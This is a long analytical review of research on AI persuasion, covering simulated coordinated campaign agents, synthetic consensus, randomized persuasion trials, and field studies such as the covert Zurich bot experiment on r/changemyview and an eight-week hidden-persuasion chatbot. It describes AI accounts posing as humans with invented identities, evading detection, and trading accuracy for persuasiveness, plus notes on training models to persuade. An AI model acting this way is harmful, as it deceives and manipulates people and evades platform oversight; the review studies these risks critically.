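A person who runs many accounts must normally tell each one what to do. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of that work the agents could do themselves. The study simulated a network like Twitter with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones, whose profiles came from real users who had discussed the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary agents shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

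The researchers gave the campaign agents different amounts of information and ran each version three times. Some agents knew only their goal, while others also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, the agents met every five rounds to review their results and suggest tactics. A separate agent then ranked the tactics and sent them back as a shared plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular planning |
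|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reshares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of their comments that went to one another | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Knowing who their teammates were helped the agents support one another about as much as regular planning did. An operator might therefore need to give a group of accounts only a goal and a list of its members. Even without the list, 82% of the agents' reshares went to other campaign accounts, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. The shared hashtag may explain much of this, since at first only a teammate could have used it.

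These agents had less human direction than a traditional campaign, but people still chose the candidate, supplied the hashtag and set up the planning meetings. The word "emergent" should be used carefully outside a laboratory, because what looked like agents acting together on Moltbook was partly one person running several accounts.

The evidence of influence on the ordinary agents is weaker. These agents reshared more when the campaign was better organised, but they did not comment more often, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience. More than 80% of the ordinary agents who already shared the campaign's politics had adopted the hashtag by the time they had seen 10 campaign posts containing it, while opponents needed to see many more. Using a hashtag does not necessarily mean endorsing the campaign, as Orlando and colleagues note, because an opponent might use it to argue.

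### The argument about synthetic consensus

In the version of their article published in Science in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms are dangerous largely because they can fake public agreement. The Max Planck Society's summary of the article, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, describes the central risk as the illusion that everyone is saying the same thing, in addition to false content. On this view, a community can refute every false post and still be misled about how many people agree, because the impression of agreement does not depend on any single post.

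The argument rests on how people use others' opinions as evidence. Suppose five residents look into the pool's finances independently, each with a 60% chance of reaching the right conclusion, and all five say the pool should close. A neighbour who began with no view could reasonably be 88% confident that they are right. If one resident had looked into the finances and the other four had copied the answer, the neighbour should be only 60% confident. If the five are personas whose operator would have posted the same thing whatever the finances showed, their agreement is no evidence.

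Schroeder and colleagues believe that AI agents make this mistake easier to induce, because accounts that vary their wording look independent. The same opinion could then appear in groups that normally disagree and look like common ground. Real members who accept it may repeat it. They also argue that accounts which stay in a community for a long time could gradually change its language and sense of identity, which a single message could hardly do.

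Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and engagement more than authenticity, and they think a move to smaller communities or verified news outlets could limit them. An earlier version of their paper concedes that field experiments have found modest changes in attitude, if any. It also addresses the failure to detect any effect of Russia's 2016 operation, arguing that people ran the operation by hand, with limits on cost and speed that AI removes, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. This is a reason to expect larger effects from future operations, but it is a prediction. If readers ignored the Russian posts because they already held firm views, cheaper and faster posting would not persuade them.

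The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows a rough comparison between synthetic consensus and single messages, which the article does not make. Suppose an operator publishes one good argument that raises every member's starting view from 0.40 to 0.43 and then leaves. Opinion stays at 0.43. It would settle at the same level if planted accounts instead made up 5% of voices indefinitely and susceptibility (λ) were 0.5. At that susceptibility, a moderately persuasive message is as dangerous as the synthetic consensus and takes much less work. At λ = 0.9, the message would have to move everyone to 0.59 to match the planted accounts. The claim that consensus is the greater danger therefore holds in communities where members depend heavily on one another's opinions, but may fail elsewhere.

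### Simulated members and real people

The simulations by He and colleagues and by Orlando and colleagues represent operators more realistically than communities. Their planted accounts are language models, as a real operator's would be, but so are the members, who stand in for people. The simulations therefore give direct evidence that campaign agents can organise themselves, at least in a simulated network. The members' changes of stance are evidence about people only if the models respond to pressure as people do.

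He and colleagues compared their simulated members with the Reddit users they were based on. The members scored 0.68 for reproducing the users' stances, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a baseline scored 0.39. Their changes of stance over time were also closer to the real ones than the baseline's were. But this comparison only tests behavior in ordinary discussion. The simulation is supposed to predict how people react to 80 planted accounts, and nobody knows how the same Reddit users would have reacted.

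A simulation can resemble a forum in some respects and still lack the features that matter for persuasion. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. As on real forums, a few members do most of the posting. But the researchers designed the personas to seem plausible and did not match them to Voat's actual users. On opening a thread, the agents see at most three earlier replies. They also have no memory, so they could not come to trust an account they had known for months. The agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation did have memories, but the runs lasted only 50 rounds.

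The choice of language model may also affect the results of a simulated forum, as it did when models played the naming game with each other. If so, the 12.5 and 33.2 points in He and colleagues' study partly reflect the model used to simulate the members.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend simulation both for testing detectors and for finding the limits of a swarm's persuasive power. Finding those limits depends much more on simulated members behaving like real people, and small experiments with human participants give some reason to doubt that they do. In a simulation by He and colleagues, doubling the number of agents from 80 to 160 increased the shift in opinion. But Song and colleagues' human participants did not shift their opinions significantly more with five agents than with one.

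## Controlled experiments on how well language models persuade

Randomized experiments can measure how far a language model moves real people's opinions, which simulated forum members cannot show. In most of these experiments, participants rate a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a model that argues for one side, while a control group has no persuasive conversation. In the largest recent trials, one conversation of about ten minutes moved opinions on policy by roughly 9 to 13 points on average. Opinions of US presidential candidates moved by 1.5 to 4 points.

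### Language models against human persuaders

Until the middle of 2025, the evidence suggested that models persuaded about as well as people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models with human persuaders. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This is the difference between models and people, so a value near zero does not mean that the models failed to persuade anyone.

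The studies behind this average differed widely. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the type of model, the format and the topic together, conversations were clearly more persuasive than single messages. But they warn that 12 results are too few for such an analysis. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

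Their search for studies ended in May 2025. Newer models have since out-persuaded much stronger human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments in which people and models tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions for a median of 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

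| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
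| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 12.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. Of the participants who initially disagreed with the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

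The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

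Akbulut and colleagues found no significant effect on donations, but they compared their model with one-sided cards, whereas the control group in this study received no appeal. The researchers had also told the model to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. The result is good evidence that a model can change what people do as well as what they say. However, the stakes were very low, and the canvassers had to type their appeals, so the study provides little evidence of how they would have done in person.

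### Candidates and ballot measures

Opinions on a famous politician are harder to change. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a study in Nature that tested chatbots before elections in three countries. About two months before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The US sample had 2,306 people, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles tested before their 2025 elections, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

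News reports often say that chatbots are about four times as persuasive as political advertisements. That figure compares the 3.9-point shift produced by the model arguing for Harris with the effects of advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The model arguing for Trump was only about one and a half times as persuasive as those advertisements.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, as saying that roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland and about one in 25 in the United States switched their voting intention. He added that intending to vote a certain way is not the same as doing so.

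Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift of all was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. The sale of a town swimming pool is probably more like the ballot measure than a presidential race, since few residents will have long-settled opinions on it. If so, the experiments on American elections may understate how much a model could sway people in a local dispute.

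### Conversation, facts and training

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated why some models persuade better than others. Their study, later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information the models had about each participant.

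Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. Smaller studies have not always found conversation more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

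Forum members who read a thread without posting are more like the participants who only read a message. Judging by the percentages, a single message had about 67% to 70% of the effect of a conversation. A persona that argues at length with one member might therefore have a smaller effect on each silent reader than on that member, but a larger effect on the silent readers combined, if they follow the argument as closely as the paid participants did.

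The models were most persuasive when told to present facts and evidence, producing an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

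That figure is a correlation, and models that make more claims may differ in other ways too. But two experiments support the idea that facts account for much of the models' persuasiveness. In the election study, models became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested models that were limited to writing no more, and no faster, than elite debaters. The debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds, while the models normally wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and eliminated the models' lead over the coached debaters.

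The limits affected length, speed and facts together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Participants found the slower version's arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of its warmth and understanding fell by less, and they found it more human-like. A planted account that wrote as briefly as most members do would therefore lose much of the advantage models have shown in these trials, although it might still argue as well as a coached champion debater. It would lose less on a forum where long posts are normal.

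Further training can also make a model more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate earlier successful conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

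Model size mattered less. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. An operator therefore does not need the largest model. An operator could also train an openly available model to persuade and run it privately, which the safeguards AI companies build into their own services cannot prevent.

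### The cost in accuracy

The instructions and training that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were rated as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

GPT-4o also made more claims when told to use facts, with more than 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Participants therefore received at least 15 accurate claims, up from at most 8, and about 10 inaccurate ones, up from about 2. The researchers estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

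Models do not seem to persuade people through falsehoods. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. According to Waldron, Rand suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. In the election study, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand attributes this to the models' training data.

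Participants in the 2026 experiments were about as likely to think that their persuader had lied or made things up when many of the claims were false as when few were. They also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Moderators therefore cannot expect readers to notice false claims just because there are more of them.

### Personalization

A model that knows someone's age, politics or personality could choose the arguments most likely to work on them. The best-known evidence that this makes a large difference comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 received demographic information about its opponent. When it had that information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent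 were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. Without it, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) presents the first figure as an 81.7% higher chance of agreement and as a sign of how powerful personalization is. Both descriptions exaggerate the result. The 81.7% is an increase in odds, which would raise a 50% chance of agreement to about 65%. The figure also compares personalized GPT-4 with a human debater, so it combines the effect of personalization with the effect of using GPT-4. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 removes the second effect and leaves odds about 50% higher for GPT-4 with personalization than without it.

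Larger studies have found much less benefit from tailoring messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave participants' demographic details to GPT-4 and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between its tailored and generic messages. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

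The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalization. One gave the model the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. The other two used this material for training, along with nine more pieces of demographic and political information. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the study's average shift of 9.4 points. None of the methods ever added as much as 1 point.

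The difference in units does not explain the disagreement between the studies. An odds ratio of 1.5 is about 0.22 standard deviations under a standard conversion. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example, 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, so the first estimate is still more than ten times the second.

Sample size probably explains much of the remaining gap. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each condition, so the true gain from personalization could be far smaller than they measured. The 2025 study has a narrow confidence interval, from 0.22 to 0.64 points, so it is the better guide to how much a short profile adds to persuasion in a single conversation.

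The type of information may also matter. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political advertisements to readers' personalities in four studies and found the matched versions more persuasive, although the effects were small. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that personality traits and moral values are more useful to a persuader than demographic details. Hackenburg and Margetts, in a *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), agree that their result does not rule out gains from better models or other methods. However, the 2025 study used participants' own reasons for their views, which should be at least as informative as their age or sex, and the gain was still small.

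Personalization does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. In a small trial in *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalized model shifted participants by 0.48 points on the study's rating scale, compared with 0.78 for a model given simple instructions. A version that combined personalization with statistics shifted them most, but the estimates are imprecise.

A model can also adapt to someone during a conversation without a profile. If a resident mentions that she swims every morning before work, the model can respond to that even if it was given no details about her beforehand. The trials with conversations therefore measured only how much a profile added to what participants revealed as they talked. A model running a planted account could learn much more from several years of a member's posts, and none of these trials gave a model that kind of history. The evidence gives good reason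 to doubt that demographic targeting makes AI much more persuasive, but it does not cover an operator who has studied one particular community.

### How much remains after a month

In the 2025 study, participants who had talked to GPT-4o answered the same questions again a month later, and between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. Rand gave AFP a somewhat higher figure for Britain, about half, and said that a third of the effect remained in the United States.

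In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from their 2026 experiments. In the three studies of opinion, 2,782 people responded, typically ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave away.

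Because the change in opinion lasted, participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect also seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If it shrank at a constant rate to about 14% of its original size after ten months, 82% would remain after one month, but the earlier study found only about 40%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

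The experiments on repetition did not establish how fast a change in political opinion fades, but these results give a rough rate. If a member had one such conversation a month, each added 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift lasted until the next, the total shift would level off just below 17 points. However, no trial described here tested repeated conversations.

### Telling people that an AI wrote the message

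Covert use of AI would matter more if people discounted arguments they knew came from a machine. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025; published in PNAS Nexus in 2026). Participants read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

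The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the label made almost no difference. Messages with the AI label raised support by 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw the AI version believed it.

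Other studies seem to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, lists several in which people preferred messages attributed to humans or judged AI-labelled arguments less persuasive. But many of these studies asked people to rate a message or its author, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether participants' own views changed. A reader can dislike the idea of a machine-written argument and still accept its conclusion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also distinguishes how persuasive a message seems from how much it changes people's views.

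Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite, rather than because of, people's awareness that they are AI. If so, chatbots could be somewhat more persuasive when they are disguised as humans.

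Hiding that an AI wrote an argument therefore seems to do little to make it more persuasive, so a label alone would do little to protect readers from being persuaded. A label would still let community members know what they were reading, and moderators could use it to enforce a rule against bots.

The label experiment tested only one of the four things that covert persuasion can hide. Its human author was an unnamed policy expert, not an invented lifeguard, and no participant saw eight accounts that appeared to agree independently. An invented lifeguard or faked agreement gives readers an extra reason to believe a claim, and disclosure would remove that reason. Knowing whose side a speaker is on may also matter more to readers than knowing whether it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models changed people's minds less when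 people saw them as politically biased. A notice that the developer runs the pool bot could weaken its arguments in a way that the words "written by AI" would not.

### From paid participants to forum members

Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part and was paid. They could leave the conversations after two exchanges, but most stayed much longer, which suggests that they found them interesting. However, they had already set the time aside, whereas an operator must first get community members to engage with a bot. Waldron notes that Rand considers this a high bar.

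Most participants also knew they were talking to an AI. In both the election study and the 2025 study on what makes models persuasive, the researchers told them so beforehand. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers did not tell participants what they were talking to or ask what they had guessed. This is closer to covert use, but the models did not spend months building a reputation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. Familiarity could help a planted account that has become well known in a community, or the real members who argue against it.

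The conversations were also private, so nobody else could question the model's figures or post a better source, as members of a forum can.

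## Field experiments in which people did not know they were being persuaded by an AI

In most of the laboratory trials, participants had agreed to discuss politics with a persuader, but in two field experiments, researchers concealed the persuasion. A University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum, and about 8% of them received the forum's mark for changing someone's view. In the other experiment, for eight weeks, a chatbot argued against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, with almost no effect.

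### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a forum with nearly 4 million users, post opinions they accept may be flawed and ask for counterarguments. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply awards its author a delta (∆). The forum forbids undisclosed bots and AI-written comments.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team replied to posts there through accounts that looked like ordinary members. It described the work in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which it later withdrew. The team first filtered out posts that a model could answer only by knowing about recent events. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

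- In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply saw only the post.
- In the personalized condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models writing the reply received these guesses.
- In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas in the past.

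For each post, the models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose one by comparing them in pairs. A researcher then checked the chosen reply for harmful content. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and are much less capable than current ones.

Many of the replies included invented biographical details. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. The check for harmful content evidently missed some, since one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

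The team tried to launch 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, according to Ho in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other members cannot see what it posts. The other 13 accounts wrote about 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be their combined output, because if each account had posted that often, they would have passed the experiment's total of 1,783 comments within a fortnight. The forum received about 7,000 comments a day, so these accounts wrote roughly 0.2% of them.

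Reddit's filters stopped 62% of the accounts, but neither Reddit's staff nor the moderators realised that one team was running them all. The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after collecting the data. According to the draft, no member had suggested that an AI wrote the comments. The accounts earned more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, in about four months.

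The moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April, published a list of the accounts and complained to the university. They asked for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Lee said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing legal demands against the university and the team.

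The university had already investigated and given the project's leader a formal warning, but it still defended publication. In a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, it called the risks minimal and argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. By 30 April, it was telling journalists that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

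### How often the accounts earned a delta

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. That is a rate of 7.7%. The rates in *Can AI Change Your View?* are all higher.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 6.7 |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 6.2 |
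| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 3.3 |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | 1 |

The two sets of figures must describe different comments, because an overall rate cannot be lower than the rate in every one of its parts. They differ mainly because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. They had replied to 1,061 posts when they wrote the draft, and this exclusion left 478. The published rates and intervals imply about 70 deltas among those 478 posts, a rate of 14.6%. If the other 67 deltas went to the other 1,305 comments, those comments had a rate of only about 5%.

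Those 1,305 comments include replies to posts that were gone by the time the researchers counted. They probably also include comments written after the draft, which describes the experiment as still running. Some may have come from shadow-banned accounts, whose comments could not earn a delta because the posters never saw them.

Leaving out deleted posts could make the AI look more persuasive than it was, because posters delete their posts after the AI has replied, and the replies can influence that decision. This would happen if posters who disliked the replies tended to delete their posts, and posters who liked them tended to stay and award deltas. There is still a reasonable case for leaving deleted posts out, because a poster who removes a post the same evening may never have read the replies.

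The researchers removed deleted posts when they calculated the AI rate, but they do not report doing the same for the human rate. If they did, the fair comparison is between 14.6% for the AI comments and 2.7% for people, so the AI comments did 5.4 times as well. If they did not, and none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the fair AI figure for comparison is 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, which is 2.4 times the human rate. The overall rate of 7.7% is 2.8 times the human rate.

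The table also shows no clear benefit from profiling the posters. The personalized replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. With about 160 posts in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, but the result fits the laboratory trials in which a short profile added very little. Training on successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive, and imitating successful conversations had not helped in the laboratory either.

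### The comparison with human members

The draft's best-known claim is that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as people's replies. Deleted posts are one reason for caution, and the choice of comparison is another. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but human members chose which posts to answer. The human rate also includes every direct reply, even hasty ones, while each AI reply had been chosen as the best of 16 candidates.

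To address this, the researchers compared the AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized replies, at 18%, did better than 99% of these members and 98% of a more expert group who had already earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The community-aligned replies, at 9.0%, did better than 89% of the regular members and 75% of the experts. An AI with the overall rate of 7.7% would rank lower, but still above most people who argue on the forum regularly.

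Speed could also have helped, because the accounts usually replied soon after a post appeared, when its author was probably still reading. The researchers found that the AI's advantage remained after they accounted for the timing of comments.

A delta is harder to interpret. The poster awards it publicly, on a forum where members are supposed to be open to persuasion, and the bar can be low. The draft reproduces a discussion between people about whether to pay teachers more in subjects with staff shortages. The poster gave one delta with thanks for raising factors they had previously ignored, which falls well short of giving up the proposal. The researchers did not ask posters about their views in private or check later whether a change had lasted.

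These weaknesses also apply to the deltas that people earn, so they do not by themselves explain why the AI earned more. They would inflate the AI's advantage if posters gave deltas more freely to the kind of comment it wrote. This is plausible when a commenter claims to have survived an assault, since a poster might find it awkward to say that the commenter's experience had not persuaded them. The team did not randomize the invented identities, so it cannot separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the false persona presenting it.

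Some posters may have been bots, and a delta from a bot is not evidence of persuasion. *How Far Did They Go?* notes that members of the forum asked how the researchers could be sure the posters were people. However, human commenters were answering posts on the same forum, so bots would exaggerate the AI's advantage only if they gave deltas to AI comments more often than to human ones. The researchers report no test of whether this happened.

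The results never passed peer review. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance, which normally makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. But the moderators complained that the team had moved towards personalization without further ethical review. Because the full data are unpublished, outsiders also cannot check how much the deleted posts affected the results.

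The experiment is therefore good evidence that 2024 models could earn deltas more often than the average member while passing as people. It is weak evidence of how many times more often, and it provides almost no evidence about the many members who read the threads without posting.

### The content of the comments

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments, written by 33 accounts. Only 13 accounts lasted past the first two weeks, so the archive must include comments from accounts that Reddit had shadow-banned.

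Jaidka and Ahmed found either identity claims or what they call identity targeting in 67% of the comments. In 43%, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, as the supposed surrogate mother did. This figure matters more for covert persuasion because every such claim was false. Formal credentials appeared in only 4% of comments, while 65% appealed to personal experience, which readers have even less chance of checking than a job.

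The rest of the 67% comes from targeting, which appeared in 46% of comments. This category was very broad, and a comment could fall into it without using the poster's profile. One published example counts as targeting because it mentions teenagers, and another because it mentions Europeans and American tourists. A comment about either group could be a reply to the post's topic, written with no knowledge of the poster.

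About 75% of the comments referred to outside sources such as laws, research or reports. This resembles the laboratory finding that models persuade best when they supply many facts. The median comment was 226 words long, which left plenty of room for facts. Jaidka and Ahmed counted the references but did not check their accuracy.

Disagreement appeared in 93% of comments, which is not very surprising because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so most were probably direct replies. The 73% of comments that conceded or agreed with something are more informative. Together, these figures mean that at least 66% of comments both agreed and disagreed with something, a common way to make criticism easier to accept.

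Jaidka and Ahmed argue that this style differed sharply from human writing on the forum. Earlier research found that most human counter-arguments there make no claim to authority, and that agreement and disagreement are about equally common. But those figures come from other collections of comments. If those collections included replies further down a thread, where members are free to agree, some of the difference is due to where the comments appeared in the thread. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that the AI comments still need to be compared with human replies in the same threads.

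A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned all the labels. This made it practical to label every comment, but it also means that the percentages depend on how well the model understood the categories. A related model, Llama 3.1 405B, had written some of the comments. Human checking varied a great deal:

- For identity, the researchers reviewed 100 cases and found no systematic mistakes.
- For disagreement and outside sources, they relied on another study that had tested the same categories on similar material, so nobody validated the 93% and 75% figures on these comments.
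- For signs of biased reasoning, such as generalizing from one vivid story, two people reviewed 400 of the model's labels. They agreed with about 95% of them, but the researchers had already used the same cases to improve the instructions, so they treat that accuracy as an upper limit.

Appeals to vivid or memorable cases appeared in 44% of comments. Jaidka and Ahmed found confirmation bias in 24%, which ranked it fifth of eight biases, although they also call it especially prevalent.

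The analysis cannot show which of these tactics worked. The archive does not identify the condition or the model behind each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare comments that earned deltas with those that did not. References to outside sources may have persuaded posters, or language models may simply produce them when asked to argue.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

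*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on hidden persuasion in a private setting, with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a chatbot built to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy, without saying so, whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

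Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a policy question with two possible answers, the effect was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. If attitudes had the 25-point standard deviation used in earlier examples, the attitude shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points on a 100-point scale. The 9-point shift is similar to the laboratory results, so the small effect of the hidden arguments cannot be explained by people who were unusually hard to persuade or a topic on which nobody would change their mind.

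The hidden arguments may have had no effect. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin, but even without the adjustment, the largest effect within it is about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

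The difference has at least two possible explanations. The topic may have come up so rarely that most people heard few of the arguments. If it came up for only one person in ten, and the chatbot moved those people as far as an open conversation would have, the average across the whole group would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. Alternatively, the topic may have come up often, but a passing argument during some other task may have had little effect. The two averages are compatible with either explanation. Which one is right matters because an operator who controlled a chatbot could deal with the first problem by making it raise the topic more often, although users might then notice.

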